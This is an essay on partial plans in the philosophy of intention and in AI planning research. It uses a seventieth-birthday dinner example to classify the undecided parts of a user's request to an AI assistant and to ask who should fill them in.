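# Intentions as partial plans, and what an assistant should do with the parts a user has not decided

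## A request with undecided parts

People often commit to doing something before they have worked out how to do it, and sometimes before they have worked out exactly what it is. For example, someone might decide to move to Lisbon in the spring before she has a flat, a moving firm or a date. She has a *partial plan*, a plan that someone has committed to although some of its steps, or some details of its aim, are still undecided.

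She can deal with the open parts of the plan as they come up if she carries it out herself. That gets harder once she gives the work to somebody else. A caterer or builder who receives an incomplete request has to handle each missing part somehow, even if only by ignoring it. The same is true of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take requests in ordinary language and can now search, write and make bookings for a user as well as answer questions. A *gap* is any part of the task that the request does not determine, for whatever reason.

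### Six kinds of gap

Suppose a user tells her assistant, "Organise a dinner for my father's seventieth birthday on the 14th." She has decided that there will be a dinner for her father and that the assistant will organise it. The 14th could be the date of the birthday or of the dinner, but this section assumes it is the dinner. Nearly everything else is missing from the request, for quite different reasons.

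A gap in a request is *settled but unsaid* when the user has decided the matter but has not told the assistant. The guest list is one example: she has known for weeks whom she wants at the table and could type out the names in a minute. Such gaps are common in shopping. In an example from *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of tests for how well assistants work with users, someone looking for running shoes does not mention a size until the assistant asks for it.

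Now suppose that her father walks with a frame and cannot climb stairs, so the restaurant has to be one he can get into. She has not told the assistant this either, but here she had not made a decision that she could have passed on. It did not occur to her that anyone would book a first-floor dining room without a lift for his birthday. A *tacit assumption* is something the user relies on without having stated or considered it. If the assistant asked, "Is there anything else I should know?", she might well sincerely answer no, but she would reject the first-floor dining room at once if the assistant proposed it. The Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) document on how its models should behave, gives a more serious example in which a user asks an assistant to clean up the desktop and it deletes all the files, which few users would think to rule out.

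A gap is *fixed by the task* when the right way to fill it depends on facts about the work or the world, whether or not the user knows them. For example, the restaurant requires a deposit by Friday, and no one on the user's side can change that. She may not know about the deposit, in which case asking her about it would get at most a guess, which wouldn't change the deadline.

The restaurant then offers two tables. Both seat the whole party, both are well away from the kitchen, and her father can reach either one. She does not mind which she gets. An *indifferent choice* is an open choice on which the user has no preference and needs none. She needs none here because she will still have no preference on the night itself and will not wish that somebody had consulted her.

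She hasn't decided on the menu either, but she has put that decision off deliberately. The kitchen will cook individual dishes for eight people but requires a set menu for twenty, so she is waiting until she knows the head count. This is a *deferred choice*, one that the user knows is open and has decided to leave for later. An assistant that pressed her on the menu today would be asking her to undo a sensible decision.

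The last undecided part is what sort of evening this should be. It could be a quiet meal with the handful of people her father sees every week, or a noisy room full of former colleagues, with speeches and a slideshow. The user has not weighed these against each other. She said "a dinner" with only a vague picture in mind. An *unformed choice* is one on which the user has no preference yet but would care about the result, and she may not even know that the question exists. *AcCoRD* gives a smaller example, in which a shopper who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in running shoes comes across a shoe that has one and realises that this is what she wants.

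The choice of table and the choice of what sort of evening to have are easy to confuse, because when the user makes the request, she has no preference to report about either. They differ in how much the outcome will matter to her. She loses nothing if the assistant picks the other table. But if it books the noisy room and her father spends his seventieth birthday wishing he were at home, she will care a great deal, and she will be right to feel that the assistant should have checked with her first.

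The guest list and the evening can also look alike to the assistant, since both matter to her and it doesn't know what she wants for either. She can answer a question about the guest list because the list already exists. If the assistant asks about the evening, she may say "Oh, something nice", or give a hurried answer that she takes back when she sees the room. *Beyond expert users* (2026), a paper on assistants that help people choose, points to earlier research that still assumes users can state any preference when asked. That assumption is fair for the guest list, but not always for the evening.

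The eleven-word request doesn't mention the guest list, the lift, the deposit, the tables, the menu or the mood of the evening, so the assistant has to work out which kind of gap each one is. The kind depends on the particular question, the user and the time. The menu stops being a deferred choice once the head count arrives and she picks the lamb. A different daughter might have planned the quiet meal in detail and not mentioned it, which would make the sort of evening settled but unsaid. The choice of restaurant contains several gaps of different kinds: access for her father is a tacit assumption, the task fixes the deposit, and which suitable restaurant to book depends largely on the sort of evening, which she has not thought about.

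A coarser sorting may be enough for some jobs. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026), a paper on assistants that handle things like orders and refunds, uses two labels borrowed from the study of uncertainty. "Epistemic" covers missing facts, such as an order number or a rule in the company's policy. "Aleatoric" covers unresolved choices, such as which of two colours the user would like, and also the user who answers "I don't care". In the dinner request, the guest list and the deposit would both be epistemic, although the user knows the guest list and possibly doesn't know about the deposit. The table and the menu would both be aleatoric, although she is happy with any table and is deliberately reserving the choice of menu. Grouping them this way might do little harm with a refund, where the options are few and familiar, but there are more ways to go wrong with a seventieth birthday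 dinner.

### Whose choice it is

The user's father and his brother fell out years ago over their mother's house and have not spoken since. Should the assistant invite the brother?

The assistant might be able to predict her answer rather well. If it has access to her e-mail, and a decade of family correspondence there mentions the uncle only as a problem, it could put the chance of a "no" at 95 per cent. She would still have reason to be somewhat irritated if it left him out (or, worse, invited him) without asking her. A *reserved choice* is one that the user wants to make personally, even if the assistant could predict the answer. This choice certainly isn't the assistant's to make, though one could argue that it belongs to the father rather than to her.

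The opposite case is the *delegated choice*, which the user has left to the assistant, either expressly ("you pick the table") or by implication, as when she hands over the organising and with it the choice of which restaurant to ring first. *MAESTRO* (2026), a cinema-booking assistant, may act on an explicit "choose for me" under its instructions, but a user's stated basis for comparing options "does not authorize selecting the top-ranked option".

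The reason a part of the plan is missing does not determine who should decide it. The user may have decided about the uncle long ago, put the matter off until she has talked to her mother, or avoided ever thinking about it, and in all three cases she can keep the decision for herself. She has no settled view on what sort of evening it should be, but she could still delegate that choice by telling the assistant to surprise everyone. An assistant therefore needs to know both why a part is missing and who gets to fill it in.

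### Wanting, expecting and intending

People who build and study assistants usually discuss this in terms of the user's "intent", so a fairly exact definition of intention is useful. To intend to do something is to be committed to doing it. The user intends to hold a dinner for her father on the 14th, so she has already settled whether to hold one. This commitment distinguishes her intention from two other states that people easily mistake for it.

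One is desire. The user can reasonably want both a small dinner and a big one on the 14th, but she can't reasonably intend to hold both with her father that evening. Michael Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) makes the point with his own afternoon. He can reasonably want to play basketball today and want to finish his paper today while knowing that he can't do both, but he can't reasonably intend both. Desires also range more widely than intentions, since she can want good weather on the 14th but can't intend it. An intention isn't simply the strongest desire either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains that even a very strong desire need not bring any commitment with it. The user might most want to spend the evening of the 14th on her sofa and still fully intend to host.

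An intention also differs from a prediction, though the same sentence can express either. When a user says, "I am going to spend too much on this dinner", we can tell which she means by asking her why. If she answers, "Because I always do", she is giving evidence that it will happen, so the remark was a prediction. If she answers, "Because he'll only be seventy once", she is explaining why it appeals to her, so the remark expressed an intention. This test comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), where much of the modern discussion starts. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) applies it to a student who says, "I am going to fail this exam." He is making a prediction if his reason is that he has failed all the others, and expressing an intention if it is that he wants to annoy his parents.

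Philosophers disagree about whether someone who intends to do something must also believe she will do it. "I intend to be there, but I might not be" sounds odd, and some take this as a sign that belief is part of intending, while others explain it differently. The dinner example does not depend on who is right. A forecast about the user, such as the assistant's 95 per cent estimate about the uncle, rests on evidence about her and does not commit her to anything, however accurate it is.

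Intending to do something later also differs from doing something intentionally now. On the 2nd of the month, the user can already intend to give a toast on the 14th, before taking any step towards it. On the 14th, she gives the toast intentionally. Halfway through, she may also wave a late guest towards an empty chair, which she does intentionally though she never planned it. Ordinary speech uses one family of words for both, and also for the intention *with* which someone acts, as when she rings the restaurant with the intention of booking a table. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word simply has three meanings, as "bank" has two, and philosophers still debate how the uses are related.

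A person can do something intentionally without having intended it. In *Moore on Intention and Volition* (1994), Bratman borrows an example from Gilbert Harman: a driver squeezes into a tight parking space knowing that she will scratch the next car. She scratches it intentionally, but she did not intend the scratch. Someone who intended it would check that it had happened and try again if she had missed. Suppose the user picks the 14th knowing that her cousin in Toronto cannot come that week. She has knowingly left him out, but she did not intend his absence. An assistant that treated his absence as something she intended would try to keep him away if his plans changed and he could come after all.

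The intentions behind a request are mostly about the future, and an intention about the future can be firm as a whole while its parts are undecided. Bratman built his planning theory of intention around this fact. The user is sure about the dinner, but she is unsure about much of what it will consist of, or hasn't thought about it at all.

### Two questions

For each kind of gap, an assistant could ask the user, look the matter up, choose for her and tell her, choose without telling her, wait, or show her something to react to. Each of these is right for some part of the dinner and wrong for another. Calling the restaurant, for example, would answer the question about the deposit but not the one about the uncle.

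The other question is whether "inferring intent" describes what the assistant does when it fills a gap. Similar language is common. OpenAI tells its models to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals". In Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the character the company wants its models to have, being helpful involves care for people's "deep interests and intentions". *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) calls what an incomplete request lacks "missing intent". That description seems right for the guest list, because the user has an intention about who should come and the assistant does not know it. It is much less clear what the assistant would be inferring about two equally good tables, or about an evening the user has never pictured.

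The difference between inferring a user's decision and making it for her matters to the user. Suppose the assistant books the quiet restaurant and reports, "I inferred that you wanted something intimate." If she had decided on that without mentioning it, the report is correct. If she had never considered it, the assistant has made the choice itself and presented it as something it learned about her, and she may never notice that there was anything to decide.

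## Partial plans in the planning theory of intention

People typically start with an outline of a plan, as the daughter did, and fill in the details as the time approaches. The planning theory of intention, by the Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman, explains why this is sensible rather than careless. He developed the theory in a series of papers in the early 1980s and then at length in the book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987).

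### Why decide anything in advance?

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons why people have intentions about the future instead of waiting and then doing whatever seems best. The daughter, for example, could wait until the 14th to decide what to do.

One reason to decide early is that thinking takes time, and there may not be enough of it when the time comes to act. At seven o'clock on the 14th, with her father waiting in the car, she can't start comparing restaurants. If she decides a month earlier, she can think on a quiet evening, and her decision will still shape what happens on the night.

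The other is coordination, both with other people and with herself. Once she has settled on the 14th, she can turn down a concert that evening, put some money aside and tell her aunt to book a train. Her aunt couldn't plan much if she knew only that her niece wanted to hold a dinner at some point. This is part of why Bratman treats an intention as a distinct state of mind rather than a combination of desires and beliefs, because ordinary desires and beliefs don't coordinate what people do over time the way plans do.

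The limits that make it sensible to plan also make it sensible not to plan too much. The *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a summary of his 2018 book, makes this point. Every detail takes thought. Many depend on facts she will only learn later, such as the head count, and the more of them she settles now, the more she will have to redo when something changes. Her aunt needs the date and the city to book a train, but doesn't need to know about the lamb.

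### Getting to the airport

In Bratman's example, he is staying at a hotel and intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, but he hasn't yet worked out when to leave the hotel or how to get to the airport.

Because he intends to fly, and doesn't merely like the idea, he now has to work out how to get to the airport. That problem also determines what is worth thinking about, which now includes taxi fares but not the opening hours of the hotel pool.

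He could take the afternoon limousine, but he is also planning to meet an old friend that afternoon. So he rules out the limousine without comparing its price or comfort with anything else, even though it might be the cheapest and most pleasant way to travel. Bratman describes prior intentions as a "filter of admissibility" on the options a person goes on to consider.

That leaves a cab or a bus, either of which he can take after seeing his friend. He weighs speed and convenience against cost and chooses, say, a cab at six o'clock. His earlier plans raised the question and ruled out one answer, and he uses his preferences only to choose between the remaining two.

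A man who intends to fly on Sunday can put off choosing between a cab and a bus to the airport for quite a while. If he hasn't chosen by Friday, he still intends to fly as firmly as before. If he then chooses the cab, he still has smaller questions to settle, such as which firm to ring, and he can put those off too.

### Plans that have to fit together

The norm of *consistency* ruled out the limousine. Philosophers call it a norm of rationality, a standard that people's attitudes have to meet to make sense together. Bratman distinguishes weak consistency from strong consistency. Someone's intentions are weakly consistent if she could combine them all in a single plan without contradiction. They are strongly consistent if that plan could also succeed in the world as she believes it to be. Suppose the daughter intends to hold the dinner at a particular restaurant and to seat everyone on the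 ground floor. These intentions are weakly consistent. But if she believes that the restaurant's only dining room is upstairs, they are not strongly consistent, and she has to change something.

This rests on the idea that separate intentions should combine, which philosophers call *agglomeration*. If it is rational for her to intend each of two things, it should be rational for her to intend both. Degrees of confidence don't combine this way. Someone who is 60 per cent sure of managing each of two independent things is only 36 per cent sure of managing both. Bratman uses this difference to argue against a definition on which intending to do something includes believing that one will more likely than not do it. On that definition, she could rationally intend each of the two things but not both together.

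Bratman also describes a man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and in each has to steer a missile into a target. He knows the machines are linked and will shut down if he is about to hit both targets. Each target is hard to hit and there is a reward for hitting either, so it's sensible to aim at both. But he can't rationally intend to hit both, and he has no more reason to intend one than the other. Bratman concludes that the player is trying to hit each target while intending to hit neither. People can therefore work towards incompatible results without having an inconsistent plan.

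Goldstein (2016) criticizes agglomeration in *A preface paradox for intention*, arguing that a well-known puzzle about belief has a counterpart for intention. In the original puzzle, a historian has carefully checked every claim in her book but still sensibly admits in the preface that at least one of them is false. The counterpart might be someone with forty separate plans for the month who is serious about every one of them but sure that something will fall through. Bratman's later statements of the norms allow for exceptions in cases like this. The exceptions seem right, but they do little to justify booking both the limousine and the friend for the same afternoon.

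### What has to be settled, and by when

*Means-end coherence* is the norm that deals directly with gaps. A person who intends to do something has to settle the necessary means in time to do it. In Bratman's wording, your sub-plans must be "at least as extensive as you believe is now required" to do what you plan.

Because of the word "now", a gap in a plan can be harmless at first and a mistake later. Suppose that no buses run from Bratman's hotel on Sundays and that the only cab firm takes bookings until noon on Saturday. At eleven on Saturday he can still be undecided about how to get to the airport. At one o'clock his plan is incoherent if he still intends to fly but has booked nothing and knows of no other way to get there, even though the flight is more than a day away. So the deadline for deciding depends on when the last workable option disappears, which can be long before the action.

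A single plan can contain many such deadlines. The daughter may have to pay the deposit by Friday and give the kitchen a menu by the 10th, while nobody has to decide who sits next to whom until the guests arrive. Her plan would be no more coherent if she chose the menu on the 2nd.

When a deadline arrives, coherence alone doesn't require her to choose a menu, because she could also give up the dinner. But she can't sensibly keep intending to hold it while refusing to do what she knows it depends on. In practice, there is often a third option. She might ring the kitchen and ask for two more days. In his review of the 2018 book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Elijah Millgram points out that there is rarely exactly one way to get something done, with no room to negotiate, and that people usually respond to an obstacle by looking for other options and some flexibility.

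Means-end coherence depends on the deadline she believes in. If she has never heard about the deposit, her plan can be perfectly coherent on Friday night even though she has no table for her father. Someone helping her therefore can't infer from her calm that nothing is due.

The norm also gives less guidance on the sort of evening she wants, because she hasn't decided what a good evening for her father would consist of. She still has to specify an end, whereas the airport problem concerns a means to a definite aim.

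### Sticking to the outline

A plan that someone fills in by stages has to last from one stage to the next. If Bratman reconsidered whether to fly home every time he thought about cabs, his decision would be of little use to him and even less to his spouse, who is arranging to meet him. The last of the main norms is therefore *stability*, which makes not reconsidering a settled plan the default.

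New information can override the default of keeping to a plan. People who come to believe they can't do what they intend have to think again, but another reason in favour of the plan gives them no cause to. Bratman describes a harder case between these two, in which he has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can afford them. He might change his mind if he thought it through again, but it can still be reasonable for him to go in, because rethinking takes time and may disturb other arrangements, and the gain might not be worth it. Nobody can calculate this on every occasion, so people mostly rely on habit. Bratman's view is roughly that pressing on is reasonable if the habit behind it serves the person well enough in the long run.

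J. J. C. Smart's objection to a similar defence of moral rules can also be raised against plans. He called it "rule-worship" to keep a rule when breaking it would plainly do more good. Likewise, the objection would be that it is foolish to keep to a plan out of a habit that is useful in general but harmful today. Bratman agrees that a person should reconsider when it is obvious that a change of plan would be worth the trouble and she has no special reason to distrust her own judgement.

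He suspects the answer may differ for machines. The designer of an artificial planner can build in whatever policy on reconsidering works best over the long run, even if it sometimes makes the machine keep an obviously worse plan, because the designer has to justify only the policy, not each action. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) had already sketched an architecture for such a planner.

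Stability applies to a plan's outline more than to its details. The daughter can switch from lamb to fish without reconsidering the dinner. Similarly, someone who intends to hit a target and learns that it has moved will change how she aims, and Bratman considers this kind of adjustment characteristic of having the intention.

The line between filling in a plan and abandoning it is not always clear. Millgram remarks that people with mobile phones rearrange their plans almost by the minute and then claim to be merely filling in a loose plan, though the person they fail to meet for lunch would see it differently. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman went further and argued that people improvise far more than talk of plans suggests. Even in Bratman's theory, a plan like "lunch on Thursday" can be so loose that it's hard to say what would count as keeping to it.

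### Partial plans and partial intentions

"Partial" has a second use in this literature. In *Partial Belief, Partial Intention* (2008), Richard Holton introduced the *partial intention*, which relates to an ordinary intention much as being fairly confident of something relates to simply believing it. In his example, a storm has brought down a tree and he intends to move it. He could lever it with a crowbar, cut it up with a chainsaw, drag it with a rope or call the local tree company. He doesn't know which will work best, so he prepares for several of them. Holton would say that he has a partial intention to do each.

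The four intentions conflict, since he will move the tree only once. Ordinary intentions would have to be consistent with one another, but Holton requires less of partial ones. According to Ferrero (2016), in *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions*, the planner need only have a partial belief in success, or at least not be certain of failure.

Someone with a partial plan is fully committed to it but has not settled every detail, whereas a partial intention is a weaker commitment and may come with a complete plan. The man with the tree could have agreed a price, a day and a parking space with the company and still only partially intend to use it, because he has the chainsaw ready in the garage as an alternative. The daughter has no menu or guest list that anyone else has seen, but she is not considering any alternative to the dinner.

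Luca Ferrero thinks that ordinary intentions can explain the tree example, without a special, weaker kind of intention. He describes a traveller who has decided to go to either a conference in Italy or a festival in Austria, which take place at the same time. The traveller expects to learn something that will show which is better. Until then, or until he can no longer pursue both, he fully intends to keep both trips possible. After that, he will pursue only one. Ferrero calls this a *pro-tempore disjunctive intention*, an intention to do one thing or the other that for the time being involves pursuing both. He contrasts it with the attitude of someone who wants one of two cookies on a tray and doesn't mind which. The cookie eater has no reason to protect both options, while the traveller may have to pay for two sets of bookings to keep both trips possible.

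Holton defends partial intentions by arguing that they explain particular actions. The man rings the tree company because he partially intends to have it move the tree, and Holton thinks that an intention to do one of four things can't explain that call. Ferrero replies that the larger intention explains it just as well, since ringing the company is part of keeping that option open. The larger intention may also explain why he rings now, because he will be busy later preparing for the other options. A partial intention that concerned only the company would not explain the timing. Ferrero's argument seems better to me, because a man pursuing four options has to take all four into account.

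Ferrero goes further and claims that a partial plan is a special case of his disjunctive intention. On this view, someone who hasn't decided how to take the next step intends to take it in one of several ways and is keeping them all open for now. This claim is less convincing. Bratman isn't committed to keeping both the cab and the bus available. If the bus sells out on Saturday but he can still get a cab, he has lost nothing he was committed to, whereas the traveller has lost something if the flights to Austria sell out. A partial planner may also have no options to keep open, as with the daughter, who hasn't thought of even one version of the evening. Ferrero acknowledges that keeping options open is usually less demanding in a partial plan, but he regards this as a difference of degree.

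The difference affects what a helper may do. Suppose the daughter says, "Hold both the small room and the hall until I've spoken to my mother." If her assistant releases the hall because the small room looks safer, it has broken her plan, even though she had not chosen the hall. If she had said only that she wanted a dinner, she would not have had a plan to keep both rooms available.

### Are these norms anything more than good advice?

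Some philosophers doubt that there is anything special about coherent plans. Hugh McCann raised the doubt in 1991, and Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny later developed it in papers where they call instrumental rationality and practical consistency myths. In the example of the unpaid deposit, if the dinner is worth holding, the daughter already has a good reason to pay, because paying will get her the dinner. If it isn't worth holding, she has no reason to pay, and it would be strange to hand over money just to make her intentions match. Either way, the incoherence itself seems to give her no further reason to pay, and the norms of coherence would then protect what Kolodny calls "psychic tidiness".

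In *Minimalism about Intention*, Sergio Tenenbaum argues that intentions should have a far more modest role in the theory of practical rationality and that actions should have the main one. In his later theory, as Brunero explains it in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, the requirement to take the means comes from what a person is already intentionally doing. Tenenbaum sees no need for further basic principles about plans.

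Bratman's original, practical defence was that people with limited time and a need to coordinate do better if they keep their plans in order. This supports a general policy, but it runs into Smart's problem whenever a little disorder would do no harm. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, therefore adds an argument from self-governance, meaning a person's direction of her own life. For the daughter to govern herself on some question, there has to be a fact about where she stands on it. If she intends to hold the dinner and believes that it depends on her paying today, but does not intend to pay, there may be no clear answer to whether she is for or against the dinner. Her incoherence then matters on this occasion, whatever the general policy is worth.

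He also rejects the suggestion that the fault lies only in her beliefs. Gilbert Harman observed that, roughly, people who intend to do something think they will do it. On that view, the daughter believes the dinner will happen and that she won't do what it requires, so her beliefs conflict. The reply, as Millgram recounts it, is that people can misread their own intentions. Someone who does so may have consistent beliefs about her plans while her plans are incoherent, and we would still call her irrational.

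Millgram is not convinced that self-governance can explain this much. He points out that people have children, take jobs under capricious employers and dream of being swept away by passion, none of which suggests that they value running their own lives very highly. His better objection is that a battalion commander carrying out orders isn't governing his own life, but if he fails to arrange the fuel, he makes the same mistake as anyone else who neglects a necessary step. It's hard to see why his mistake should need a different explanation.

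I don't think Bratman has fully answered this, but in practice the two sides rarely disagree about when a gap in a plan has to be filled. A sceptic about the norms would also tell the daughter to pay by Friday if the dinner is worth having, and to cancel it if it isn't.

### When someone else fills in the plan

The commander also differs from the man at the hotel because he is filling in a plan that somebody else made. In the San Francisco example, Bratman himself forms the intention, notices that he needs transport, remembers his friend, compares the cab with the bus and chooses.

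Suppose Bratman had instead told an assistant, "Get me to the airport on Sunday." The limousine might well look like the best option. The assistant would have no reason to rule it out unless it knew about the friend, and Bratman might not think to mention him, since the arrangement has nothing to do with airports. Even if the assistant did know, it would still have to weigh speed against cost for Bratman, and it might not realise that he minds paying for cabs. It also might not learn that he had decided on Sunday morning to stay another night.

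When Bratman plans alone, he doesn't need anyone's permission to choose a cab, and choosing it makes it part of his plan. If an assistant chooses the cab for him, even with perfect information, he may never have intended to take one, and he may not have meant to leave the choice to anyone else. The norms explain when he must have settled on a way to get to the airport, but not whether someone else may settle it for him or whether he then intends the result.

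## How planning programs leave steps open and fill them in

Unlike a person, a computer program can't work with an unfinished plan unless the plan's contents are stated exactly. Researchers in artificial intelligence have therefore had to write down what an unfinished plan contains and what should happen to the missing parts. Much of this work dates from the 1970s to the 1990s.

### How an option gets into a plan

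In 1988, Bratman and colleagues designed an architecture, which later researchers called IRMA, for a machine that has limited time to reason while the world changes. The architecture stores the machine's beliefs, desires and intentions, along with a library of recipes for getting things done. Four processes use these stores to fill in the machine's plans.

One example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment and has to fix a terminal with a faulty display. When Rosie intends to do something but has not settled how, the *means-end reasoner* proposes ways to do it. Picture tubes often burn out, so it proposes replacing the tube, and Rosie sets off with a new one.

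At the terminal, the robot detects that someone has turned the contrast all the way down. The *opportunity analyser*, which proposes options when the robot's surroundings change, proposes turning the contrast up. The *compatibility filter* then checks this option against the robot's existing plans. The robot already intends to fix the display by replacing the tube, so the option fails the check. Usually the program would then spend no more time on that option.

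But a *filter override* runs alongside the compatibility filter. It lists conditions under which the program should consider an option even though it conflicts with the plan. Turning a knob is far cheaper than fitting a new tube, which meets one of these conditions, so the option goes on to *deliberation*, which compares the two repairs and chooses the knob. Deliberation could also have kept the original plan, since the override only makes the program consider the option.

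In another version of the story, the old tube turns out to be repairable. The robot works through a complicated comparison and finds that repair is slightly better than replacement, but it would have done better overall to fit the new tube and go on to its next job. In a third version, the robot ignores a spare tube of a different kind beside the terminal, which can be the right policy even if the spare is a little better.

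Bratman and colleagues call a program cautious when it reconsiders and bold when it doesn't. No setting of the override makes it cautious or bold at all the right moments. If the override let through only options worth switching to, deliberation would be unnecessary, because the program could adopt whatever got through.

The architecture also shows why it helps to leave steps open. Suppose someone plans to spend all her cash at lunch and to buy a book afterwards. The two plans conflict if she has already decided to pay for the book in cash, but not if she has left the method of payment open, because she can still use a card.

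### Least-commitment planning

Earlier programs had also used unfinished plans, but only as a stage in producing finished ones. The best known is NOAH, which Earl Sacerdoti built in the 1970s. NOAH searched through unfinished plans, adding something to a plan at each step, whereas many planners of the time searched through possible states of the world for a sequence of actions leading from the present state to the goal. NOAH's approach led to *least-commitment planning*, in which a program makes a choice only when something in the plan requires it.

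*Basic POCL Planning Algorithm* gives the standard definition of a partial plan, which has four parts: steps, ordering constraints, *causal links*, and constraints on variables. Each ordering constraint puts one step before another, but together they need not settle the whole order. Causal links record which step supplies a condition that another step needs. With variables, a step can refer to "some restaurant" before anyone has chosen one. The planner also keeps a list of *open conditions*, which some step needs and nothing in the plan yet supplies.

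Suppose a planner of this kind is working on part of the birthday dinner. The daughter has baked a cake, which is at her house and not yet iced. She wants a table at a restaurant, and she wants the cake iced and at that restaurant.

The program begins with two dummy steps. Start has no preconditions, and its effects are the initial facts, including that the cake is at home. Finish has no effects, and its preconditions are the three things she wants. All three are open conditions, and the program works on one at a time.

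The planner might work on the icing first. It adds a step, "ice the cake", and a causal link from that step to Finish. She can only ice the cake at home, so "the cake is at home" becomes a new open condition. The planner has put the icing somewhere between Start and Finish without setting a time for it.

The second refinement meets that new condition without adding a step, because the cake is at home from the beginning. The planner adds a causal link from Start to the icing, which records that the cake has to stay at home until she has iced it.

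For the third refinement, the planner takes "the cake is at the restaurant" and adds a step, "deliver the cake to *r*", where *r* stands for a restaurant it hasn't chosen. Delivery takes the cake out of the house, so delivering it before the icing would undo the condition that the second link protects. Planning researchers call this a *threat*. The planner can remove the threat by putting the delivery before Start, which is impossible, or after the icing. It therefore puts the delivery after the icing, which is its first real decision about order.

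The table is still an open condition. The planner adds a step for booking one at *r*. This step doesn't interfere with the icing, so the plan lets her ring the restaurant before or after she ices the cake. The planner also leaves *r* open for as long as it can. If it had picked a restaurant at the beginning and the restaurant had been full, it would have had to undo every later choice that depended on that one.

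Postponing choices can save a lot of searching. A program that faces ten choices may have to examine 59,049 combinations if each choice has three alternatives, but only 1,024 if each has two. A planner that waits to order two steps until it has to can avoid trying both orders at every stage.

The daughter has different reasons for waiting. She put off the menu because she needed the head count, and she might put off choosing the restaurant because she wants to think about her father. The planner postpones the restaurant because nothing in the plan has forced a choice. Once a suitable restaurant has a free table, the planner can set *r* to that one, or to any other that meets the constraints. It chooses a restaurant the same way it would choose between two equally good tables. If nobody has entered a constraint about stairs, it can choose an upstairs dining room.

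### How often to reconsider

If a plan stays open for weeks, new information will arrive, and someone has to decide how much of it to consider. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulation for testing policies for this decision. A robot moves around a grid with obstacles, pushing tiles into holes. Each hole is worth a certain number of points, and new holes appear as the robot works. The experimenters can vary both the robot's policy and the behaviour of the grid.

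In one version, the robot deliberates by scoring each hole, dividing the hole's points by a measure of the effort needed to fill it. This measure is the robot's distance from the hole, plus twice the distance from the hole to each tile needed. Suppose the robot is heading for a 12-point hole four squares away, which needs two tiles, each two squares from the hole. That hole scores 12 ÷ (4 + 4 + 4), or 1. Then a 20-point hole appears 20 squares away, and the two tiles it needs are each five squares from it. It scores 20 ÷ (20 + 10 + 10), or 0.5, so the robot should carry on to the first hole.

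The override uses a simpler test. The robot reconsiders its target if the new hole is worth more than the current one by some fixed number of points. If that number is five, the 20-point hole passes the test, and the robot stops to deliberate but then keeps its original target. The test takes little computation because it ignores distance, but ignoring distance also makes it wrong in some cases.

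Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to study how often a robot should reconsider its plan. They replaced the override with a schedule. A cautious robot reconsidered at every clock tick, a bold one only when it had finished with its current hole, and a third after a fixed number of ticks. Kinny and Georgeff then varied how fast the world changed.

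When the world changed slowly, the bold robots did better because they spent no time reconsidering decisions that would have come out the same. When it changed very fast, the cautious ones did best. The robots' success also depended on how much they could find out about their surroundings and how reliably their actions worked. The results support the idea that the right amount of reconsideration depends on the environment, but a grid of holes is very different from a family dinner, where changing the restaurant also means telling twenty guests.

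A timetable is a crude policy, since the passage of time is not itself a reason to think again. Cariani's 2024 paper, *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, returns to the override and tries to give it a general rule. Cariani objects that comparing points only suits a robot whose goal is to score as many as possible. A robot that needs just two more points, and needs them quickly, should consider a two-point hole right beside it. Comparing the overall desirability of the two options would cover this case, but it takes about as much work as deliberating, which defeats the purpose of a filter.

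Cariani therefore breaks desirability down into the factors that determine it and uses only those the agent already knows or can estimate with little effort. The agent should reconsider if a conflicting option beats the current one by a large enough margin on at least one of these factors, each of which has its own threshold. She always compares the option with her current plan's answer to the same question, so she compares a new restaurant with the one she has booked, not with the cake.

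Suppose she has booked a restaurant an hour's drive away, and then another opens two streets from the father's house. Distance is easy to check and the improvement is large, so she reconsiders the booking. After deliberating, she might still reject the new restaurant because it has stairs.

In other cases, the rule could miss a restaurant that is slightly closer, cheaper and quieter, and so clearly better overall, because no single factor passes its threshold. The factors that are easy to check also tend to be numerical, such as price and distance. Whether her father would enjoy himself is hard to estimate, so it would seldom be a reason to reopen the choice. Cariani accepts this to keep plans stable. The case for the rule rests on argument for now, and he calls for simulations to compare it with its rivals.

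### Plans that several people share

All these programs plan for a single agent. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, ask what it takes for a group to have a plan that nobody has finished. Their main example is also a dinner, for which Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together.

Grosz and Hunsberger, in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, summarise what a group needs in order to have a *SharedPlan*. Each member intends that the group do the activity, and the members share a belief about how to do it, which may cover only some of the steps. One or more members have made plans for the steps identified so far. Each member also intends that whoever has taken on a step succeed at it. If the plan is partial, each member intends that the group complete the plan.

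Under this definition, Kate can intend to make an appetizer before she has a recipe, provided she has some way of finding one, such as ringing her mother or looking in a cookbook, and is committed to working out the rest of the plan. She could even plan to wait and then choose between the two. Grosz and Kraus require her to have a full plan for working out the rest. If that plan could be partial too, she might need another plan to complete it, and so on without end.

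Kate has a different kind of intention about Dan's lasagna. She intends *that* he succeed in making it. This does not commit her to working out how to make lasagna, but it rules out spinach squares for the appetizer if they need the only lasagna pan. She can respect that limit without knowing his recipe, although two people who don't know each other's full plans can also create conflicts that neither has noticed.

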